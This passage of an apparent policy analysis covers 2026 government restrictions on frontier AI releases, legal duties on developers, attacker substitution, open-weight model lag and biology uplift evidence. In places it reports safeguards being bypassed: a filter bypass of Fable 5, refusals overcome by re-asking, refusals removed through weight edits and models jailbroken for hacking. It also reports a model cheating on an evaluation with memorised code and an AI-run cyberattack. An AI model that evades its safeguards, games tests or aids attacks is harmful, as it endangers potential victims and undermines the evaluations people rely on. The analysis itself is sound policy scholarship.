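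That argument holds as long as the demonstration showed the worst the technique could do. Officials may have feared that it would lead to something more serious, or they may have known something they didn't share. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one. But the administration never published a case that anyone could check, and many security professionals protested the controls.

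Anthropic's second objection was that if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps. This is hard to answer unless officials were applying a different standard.

The legal basis was also unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies three novelties:

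- The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only model weights.
- It treated remote access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend its authority to remote access.
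- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to the Mondaq analysis, any company selling AI over the internet might need licences for its foreign users if the letter is read broadly. On a narrower reading, the department wanted to control only the offensive abilities of these particular models.

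The Commerce Department first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), Anthropic still didn't know the reason for the controls.

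### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited preview

OpenAI had a new flagship model ready in the same weeks, and the government influenced its release without issuing an order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities and, at their request, would start with a small group of partners. The group had about 20 members.

Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that customers needed the administration's approval. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the administration had approved each partner individually.

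OpenAI did not think its evidence called for such a narrow start. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below its Critical threshold. The company accepted that tests can't anticipate every use of a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But it said this kind of government involvement in access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

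The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI started releasing the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release and that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

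OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But when it agreed to do so, its main rival's best models had been offline for two weeks under a binding order, and this very likely affected its decision.

The disagreement over what "voluntary" means continued in July. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House denied dictating releases and said participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if a company is free to stay out of the arrangement but has to accept the government's view of its partner list once it joins.

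### The August framework and the September accord

The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August. By 10 September it had not released the text, CBS News (2026) reported. The executive order had not required publication, but without the text, hospitals, smaller developers and foreign customers could not tell how officials choose trusted partners or what developers must show to satisfy those officials.

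On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply after very different checks.

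CNA (2026) reported that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for making sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

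These commitments have little to do with who gets access. They address models that do more than users have authorised, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A company could meet all the deadlines and still release its next model to everyone on the first day.

### Legal duties before release

The standing legal duties on developers come from the European Union and individual US states. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. They have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. They must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model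 against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's permission, but the Commission can evaluate the model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a company that refuses. The Commission must state its grounds and, except in urgent cases, hear the company first, two safeguards that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lacked.

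California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and the results of their risk assessments. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let it delay a release.

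New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been the clearest release condition in any of the three laws, though the developer would have made the first judgement of what was "unreasonable". After negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced the prohibition with duties much closer to California's and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

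None of these laws specifies who should get a model first. A developer can comply with all of them through a broad release, a staged release or a trusted access programme, as long as it has done the required tests and paperwork.

### An exclusive period for the Pentagon

In *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposes that the government should sometimes delay a model's release to keep a military advantage. The US military builds many of its systems on commercial models. Once such a model is public, Chinese companies can copy part of its ability by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The advantage may then disappear before the military has finished installing its version.

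Under one proposal, the Pentagon would place liaison officers inside AI companies to learn about new capabilities months in advance. If the officers saw a large enough advance, the Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive use before the public release. The National Security Council would issue a "strategic overmatch" designation as legal cover for the delay, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" to compensate for lost sales. During the exclusive period, the military would adapt the model to its own data and build it into its systems.

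Elbaum cites the Arena leaderboard as evidence that the US lead is shrinking. The gap between the best US and Chinese models there fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He acknowledges that it is hard to say how much of this is due to distillation, but he thinks a significant part is, because Chinese companies lack the computing capacity to do as much trial and error as US companies. China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, and the US has about three-quarters.

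One objection is that the exclusive period only postpones copying, because a rival can start distilling within days of the public release. Elbaum replies that new models arrive every four to six months, so the US would be launching the next generation by the time a rival had copied and deployed the last one. This holds for the military, because each month of exclusive use adds a month to its lead, however fast rivals copy. But it also means that the public would face a delay with every new model. If a company releases a model every five months and the Pentagon keeps each one to itself for two, the public is always two months behind, including every hospital and power company that could have used the model for defence.

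Elbaum cites two precedents, but both give his argument limited support. He reads the June order as providing access before public release, but the order covers voluntary testing and rejects mandatory preclearance. Project Glasswing shows that a company will delay a release so others can repair their software, but it might be much less willing to delay one for a single military customer. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in court over the company's objections to some military uses of AI.

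### The case for and against state involvement

Governments know things about threats that developers don't. Intelligence agencies can see which foreign groups are attacking which systems, and may know of flaws that nobody has made public. The NSA can build that knowledge into a classified benchmark, whereas a company testing its own model has to guess what a capable attacker would try.

Another reason for governments to get involved is that a developer loses revenue by delaying a release, but if an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Developers therefore have a financial incentive to release early and broadly. Officials, however, get the blame for an attack and lose almost nothing from a delay, so they will tend to hold a model back too long.

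Some officials wanted to go much further than voluntary testing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, cite this as a sign of how quickly officials can overreach. But they also argue that the government needs more capacity to act, because otherwise its only options in the next emergency may be a crackdown or doing nothing. They consider software flaws a fairly easy case, since a few weeks may be enough to patch them. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, so officials would need early warning of a model that made biological weapons easier to design, and companies have less reason to give that warning if they expect a sudden ban.

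The main objections concern how officials used their influence in 2026. The benchmark is classified, the White House had not released the framework a month after finalising it, and Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had built the safeguards in question, received only verbal evidence. The company says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

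Secrecy also makes it difficult to rule out favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company" who gets the newest models, with no law and no oversight. The administration had criticised Anthropic for its ties to organisations that donate to liberal causes and for employing former Biden officials. It was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI while reviewing that company's model. OpenAI got a request and waited 13 days, while Anthropic got a legal order and had Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The cases aren't quite alike, since Fable 5 was already public and somebody had reported a way around its safeguards. Published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether these facts explain the different treatment.

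The government also has few people who can do this work. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI its deepest source of AI expertise and say that most other agencies sorely lack it. They would start with voluntary reviews at CAISI, partly because they think it has the best chance of keeping developers cooperative. The June order instead has the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role in designing the process. CAISI did evaluate Sol within weeks, with OpenAI's engineers available to help, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that the government or outside testers could yet do the same for many models at once.

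## Does limiting access reduce misuse?

Keeping a model from the public prevents an attack only if someone wants to do harm, could get the model if it were widely released, would get help from it that makes a real difference, and has no other way to get that help. Developers control access to their models, and their safeguards limit how much help the models give, but they can hardly change people's motives and have no control over what other companies release.

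Suppose a gang uses a public model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files so the gang can demand payment, for an attack on a hospital. The attack adds to the model's marginal risk only if the gang could not have bought the ransomware or written it with another model or on its own.

### Opportunistic and sophisticated attackers

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political cause), thrill seekers and insiders. Thrill seekers and most hacktivists are opportunistic and use whatever tools are easily available. States are sophisticated and have the staff and money to get substitutes for a restricted model. Criminals range from opportunistic to sophisticated, and some gangs include moonlighting state hackers.

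| Step from access to harm | Opportunistic attackers | Sophisticated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to do harm | Many people, mostly with modest aims | Fewer groups, often with chosen targets |
| Getting the model | Usually only if it is public | Also through stolen accounts, insiders or stolen weights |
| Getting useful help | New abilities, if they can tell good answers from bad | Mostly speed and scale |
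| Having no substitute | Until an open model catches up and is easy to use | Less often, since they have their own tools and experts |

Restricting access should therefore work best against opportunistic attackers, and among these it probably matters most for people with a little training. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that people who know nothing about security generally can't use these models to attack anyone. But someone who knows a little can pick an obscure open-source program, find perhaps ten bugs, and turn the one or two critical ones into working attacks. He also said that young bug hunters who had never been very good suddenly started finding extremely complicated flaws in 2025.

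### How quickly do substitutes appear?

Several organisations estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It also has a separate index for cyber ability, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses its own hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

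The Decoder's news article *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate from Lyptus Research. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

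| Estimate from | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
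| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI found the same match in its own tests. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" because defenders with the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

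None of these figures shows when attackers get a particular ability. Epoch's and NIST's estimates for the same model, GLM-5.3, differ by two to three months. That gap is at least as long as the head start Glasswing's members had before the release of Fable 5.

Open and closed models are hard to compare partly because models may have seen parts of a test before. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Irregular, an AI security company, that asked the model to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Code that the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis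 on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them often use outside hosting companies that may serve a worse version of an open model.

An average lag is also a poor guide to how soon open models will match the next big jump. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict when they would match Mythos Preview, which had improved on earlier models far more than usual. The next two open models gave very different impressions. CAISI reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

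Then Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On this measure, an ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April was available for anyone to download about four months later. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the danger of open weights, but NIST and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model they had tested for cyber work.

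GLM-5.3 did worse at complete attacks than at single exploits. It finished three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra finished nine of 10 in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

An attacker also has to run the model. Stamos said that GLM-5.2 is far too large for an ordinary home computer but that many hosting companies offer it cheaply. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its long attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. An opportunistic attacker would probably rent the model from a hosting company, which can close the account, but a group with its own servers doesn't run the risk of being cut off this way.

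For some attackers, an open model six months behind the best closed model can still be the most useful one available, because its safeguards are weaker. An attacker whose requests GPT-5.6 Sol refuses may get much more help from an older open model that refuses almost nothing. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by changing its weights, and Kumari reports that the altered model still did most normal tasks.

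### Rivals, leaks, theft and distillation

A substitute can also be another company's hosted model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Mythos Preview was not, so Anthropic's restriction withheld only the capabilities that users could not get from GPT-5.5 with its safeguards in place.

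People without approval can also get the restricted model itself. An approved user may share an account or lose a password, an employee may pass on access, or a thief may copy the weights. The risk of a leak increases with the number of approved organisations. If each organisation had a hypothetical 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>) and about 63% with 200.

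Restricting access still helps when an account leaks, because the leak usually lets in only one group and the developer can close the account. The forum users who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on its first day were far fewer than the customers of a public model. Stolen weights are much worse, since the thief can run them without monitoring and pass them on. Stealing weights from a well-guarded company probably takes a sophisticated attacker, but anyone could use the model if the thief published it.

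Distillation produces a weaker copy because a rival can train only on the answers it can collect. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the US models by so much on exploits. That would make sense if the US developers' safeguards kept exploit code out of those answers. In that case, safeguards on a public model could slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities, even while rivals copy its general ones.

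### What have attackers actually done with AI models?

Anthropic disclosed the clearest recorded case in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 targets around the world. According to *AI Roundup 144*, a newsletter that summarised the disclosure, AI did 80–90% of the work, including reconnaissance, writing exploit code, stealing passwords and extracting data, while people made four to six critical decisions. Anthropic believed it was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI agents.

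A state-sponsored group should be able to get substitutes, yet this one used a commercial product that anyone could buy. The newsletter suggests that US export controls had left China short of advanced chips, and that US models may have been more effective or reliable than Chinese ones. If so, stricter access could have hindered even this group. But the case doesn't show how much, because the group might have run the same operation more slowly with an open model or with more people.

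Criminals are also interested in open weights. Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, had seen the discussions. Travis Lanham, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the model could help attackers after a break-in by finding creative ways to move from one machine to the next. Neither man's account includes a confirmed attack. People on malicious forums also discussed misusing GPT-2 in 2019, without much result, but they had no model that could carry out a long attack by itself.

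We can't tell from these cases whether misuse is more common with hosted or open models. Anthropic could say how much of the work AI had done in the November case because it hosted the model and could examine the group's use of it. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, investigators would have seen the break-ins but might never have learned which model the group had used. Recorded misuse therefore makes hosted models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

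There isn't a clean before-and-after comparison either. Anthropic added safeguards when it released Fable 5 in June. By then, defenders had been patching for two months and GPT-5.5 was already on sale. Any of these could have caused a rise or fall in attacks after June.

### Does restriction misjudge how attacks work?

Some experienced security practitioners think that AI companies and the government have misunderstood what holds attackers back. Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in cybersecurity, makes the broadest version of this argument in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. Saxe says that long before modern AI, attackers could generally break into networks whenever they chose. In Saxe's experience, testers hired by companies to try to break in succeeded alarmingly often. Saxe therefore thinks attackers gain little from more zero-days, flaws that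 the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Saxe also argues that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI tools would already have caused a wave of breaches. Many intrusions stay hidden, but attackers who stay active on a network are occasionally seen, so a large increase should be visible, and he sees none. Defenders are short of labour, and AI agents could find and fix far more problems than human engineers have time for. Saxe thinks building such systems will take a very wide group of people, including security staff at thousands of companies, students, academics and hobbyists, and a restricted release leaves most of them out.

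Stamos, who organised an open letter against the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, makes a narrower argument. He told Hendrix that the affair began when Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models in its data centres, found ways past Fable's outer filter and got the model to find individual flaws and write short demonstrations of them. Like Anthropic, Stamos objected that other public models, including Chinese ones, could do the same, so blocking Fable did nothing to keep this ability from attackers.

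But Stamos also said that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and is particularly good at writing working exploits. A customer can give it an enormous codebase, let it work for hours and ask for a complete attack. Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable to do this. Stamos's argument is very convincing for a public model with imperfect filters, like Fable, but much weaker as a case for releasing Mythos without filters.

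Both men's arguments draw on a long history of dual-use security technology. Saxe cites the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, and researchers and companies fought the rules until the government relaxed them. He also cites later disputes over Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, and Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many hacking tools. Another of his examples is fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed data until it crashes. He says people raised the same fear each time and that the argument for openness won because it was correct.

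The precedents do show that experts can overestimate the danger of a public tool and that restrictions can hurt defenders. But each of them differs from a model that writes exploits:

- Encryption mainly protects its users. Governments worried that it would hide criminals' and foreign states' messages, and nobody needed it to break into a computer.
- Metasploit collects exploits that people have already written, many of them for flaws that have a patch. Defenders can look up what is in the collection.
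- Fuzzing finds crashes, but somebody with considerable skill then has to work out whether a crash is exploitable and write the attack.

The danger is greatest between the publication of a patch and its installation, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Turning a patch into an attack used to require scarce expertise in reverse engineering. A model such as Mythos Preview can do that work itself, as many times as the user can afford. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of them by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

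Open models can now turn known browser flaws into working exploits too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six Firefox releases, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one for $20.40. This took eight hours of model run time and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

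Saxe could reply that even a cheap Firefox exploit adds little if a gang can already get into most companies with stolen passwords or through badly configured servers. This is plausible for poorly defended organisations, but cheap exploits should help attackers against those that have fixed the obvious weaknesses. His argument also deals mainly with how attackers get in. In the November 2025 case, AI also did much of the work after that, such as collecting passwords and extracting data, and this work limits how many victims a group can handle at once.

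His observation that there was no wave of breaches is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence against restriction, because Anthropic was withholding its best exploit-writing model for part of the period he describes. The lack of a wave could mean that exploits hardly matter, or that would-be attackers couldn't get the model. GLM-5.3 is a harder test of his claim because anyone has been able to download it since August.

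But open models also weaken the argument for restriction. If GLM-5.3 can write exploits at these prices, withholding a model of similar ability prevents few attacks. Restricting Mythos Preview probably made the most difference between April and August. Restricting a newer model can now protect only against what it does better than GLM-5.3. Restricting Astra may still make a considerable difference, because it finished many more of Irregular's scenarios.

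Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. But Z.ai had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

The two sides also disagree about who would adapt faster to open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has AI engineers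 who can set up a new model during an emergency and very few hospitals do.

### Why biology is different

The argument for broad release is strongest in cybersecurity because people can use the same AI capability to attack software or to repair it. Once a company has found a flaw and written a patch, it can send the patch to every customer. No comparable fix exists for a new biological virus, since vaccines take much longer and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Lohn notes that cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than a biological pathogen could be.

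Restricting help with dangerous biology also leaves out far fewer defenders than restricting help with finding software flaws. Software has hundreds of thousands of potential defenders, by Anthropic's estimate, but few people need instructions for making a virus more dangerous to defend against it. Most of these people work in laboratories and public health agencies, which a developer can vet.

However, dangerous biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology, because vaccine research, gene therapy and weapons development use the same techniques. The drawbacks of restriction are smaller in biology only if the filters are fairly precise, and Fable 5's were not at first.

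Using AI to cause biological harm also requires laboratory work. A model can write and run a software exploit, but a person has to grow cells, handle samples without contaminating them and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. AISI reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but this doesn't mean that a beginner with such a model can carry out the experiments.

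Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out the procedures without being taught the methods, and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

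The tasks together resembled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type not known to cause disease. They also practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid and measured RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. Because a novice without AI would use the internet instead, the comparison with the internet measured something close to marginal risk.

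| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), and the difference in cell culture narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%). AI users also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

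Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both a moderate reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it less reliable than the planned comparison.

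The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The models are also old now. Participants used the best ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the study's last weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so filters did not cause the low success rate in the core tasks.

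Some of the difficulty had little to do with the quality of the answers. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. The laboratory provided the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that controls outside the model, such as those on suppliers of dangerous materials and synthetic biology services, also reduce the risk. It concluded that the best models then gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That conclusion no longer holds for cyberattacks, but the trial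 gives it some support for novices in biology, at least for the models of that time.

The trial provides much less evidence about people who already have laboratory training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI models because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If this is right, the most dangerous users in biology are a small number of trained people, who may be hard to distinguish from the researchers a vetting programme is meant to serve.

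## When does a head start for defenders justify delaying release?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes early access to Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders. Defenders benefit only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model some other way, and everyone else goes without the model in the meantime. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* stresses that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay vulnerable.

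In 2026, several researchers described the race between defenders and attackers mathematically. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in their formulas, so a company can't use the results to calculate how many weeks to wait. The results are more useful for working out what an argument for delay depends on.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use model and asks which release policy would be best for society. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who become more numerous as public access gets easier. The defenders are a large, scattered population that includes the maintainers of many separate pieces of software. The laboratory has four options:

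- **Controlled access:** it hosts the model or otherwise decides who may use it.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set time τ.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** it publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** it publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

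Under controlled access, anyone left out has to find a substitute, and Commey treats the time this takes as random. The starting values are λS = 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and λD = 0.70 per year for defenders. Anyone still searching has the same chance of finding a substitute each day, so the average wait is 1/λ years, or about 13 months for attackers and 17 months for defenders. Each rate combines every route to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release.

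Commey then calculates how long each group has the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ. The result, λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), increases with λ, so restriction gives attackers a discounted access advantage exactly when λS is greater than λD. With ρ = 0.35, attackers get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for anyone who has access from the start. The attackers' advantage is about two discounted months.

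This result is close to common sense, and Commey calls the mathematics elementary. It doesn't show that release is better, because release would give attackers immediate access too.

A second calculation measures how much a release adds for each group by a given date. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, the gain is proportional to e<sup>−λt</sup>, the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years. After one year, that chance is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so release adds more for defenders. It is close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a substitute.

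The assumption of equal usefulness has some support. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) finds that offensive and defensive AI capabilities overlap considerably and often have similar value for both sides. But Commey's own starting values make the model slightly more useful to attackers (1.10 versus 0.95). With those values, release adds more for sophisticated attackers than for defenders over roughly the first seven months, and more for defenders only after that. (This leaves out the extra value that Commey assigns to having many defenders work in parallel.)

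There may also be a value of λS above which broad release is better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the comparison, this threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ). Here θ is the net harm to society from releasing the weights if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm these attackers would do if they had the capability from the start.

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.5, release is better if attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about four months. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and permanent losses are so large that release is worse however quickly attackers find substitutes.

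CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands* argues that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models, whatever the rules, and that what matters is whether defenders can get them too. Commey considers the extreme case, in which a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Restriction then takes tools away from defenders without changing the state's capability, so it is justified only by the misuse and permanent losses it prevents elsewhere. But CEPA's premise is much weaker, since it assumes only that attackers will eventually have capable models, and a defender-first window is useful in the time before they do.

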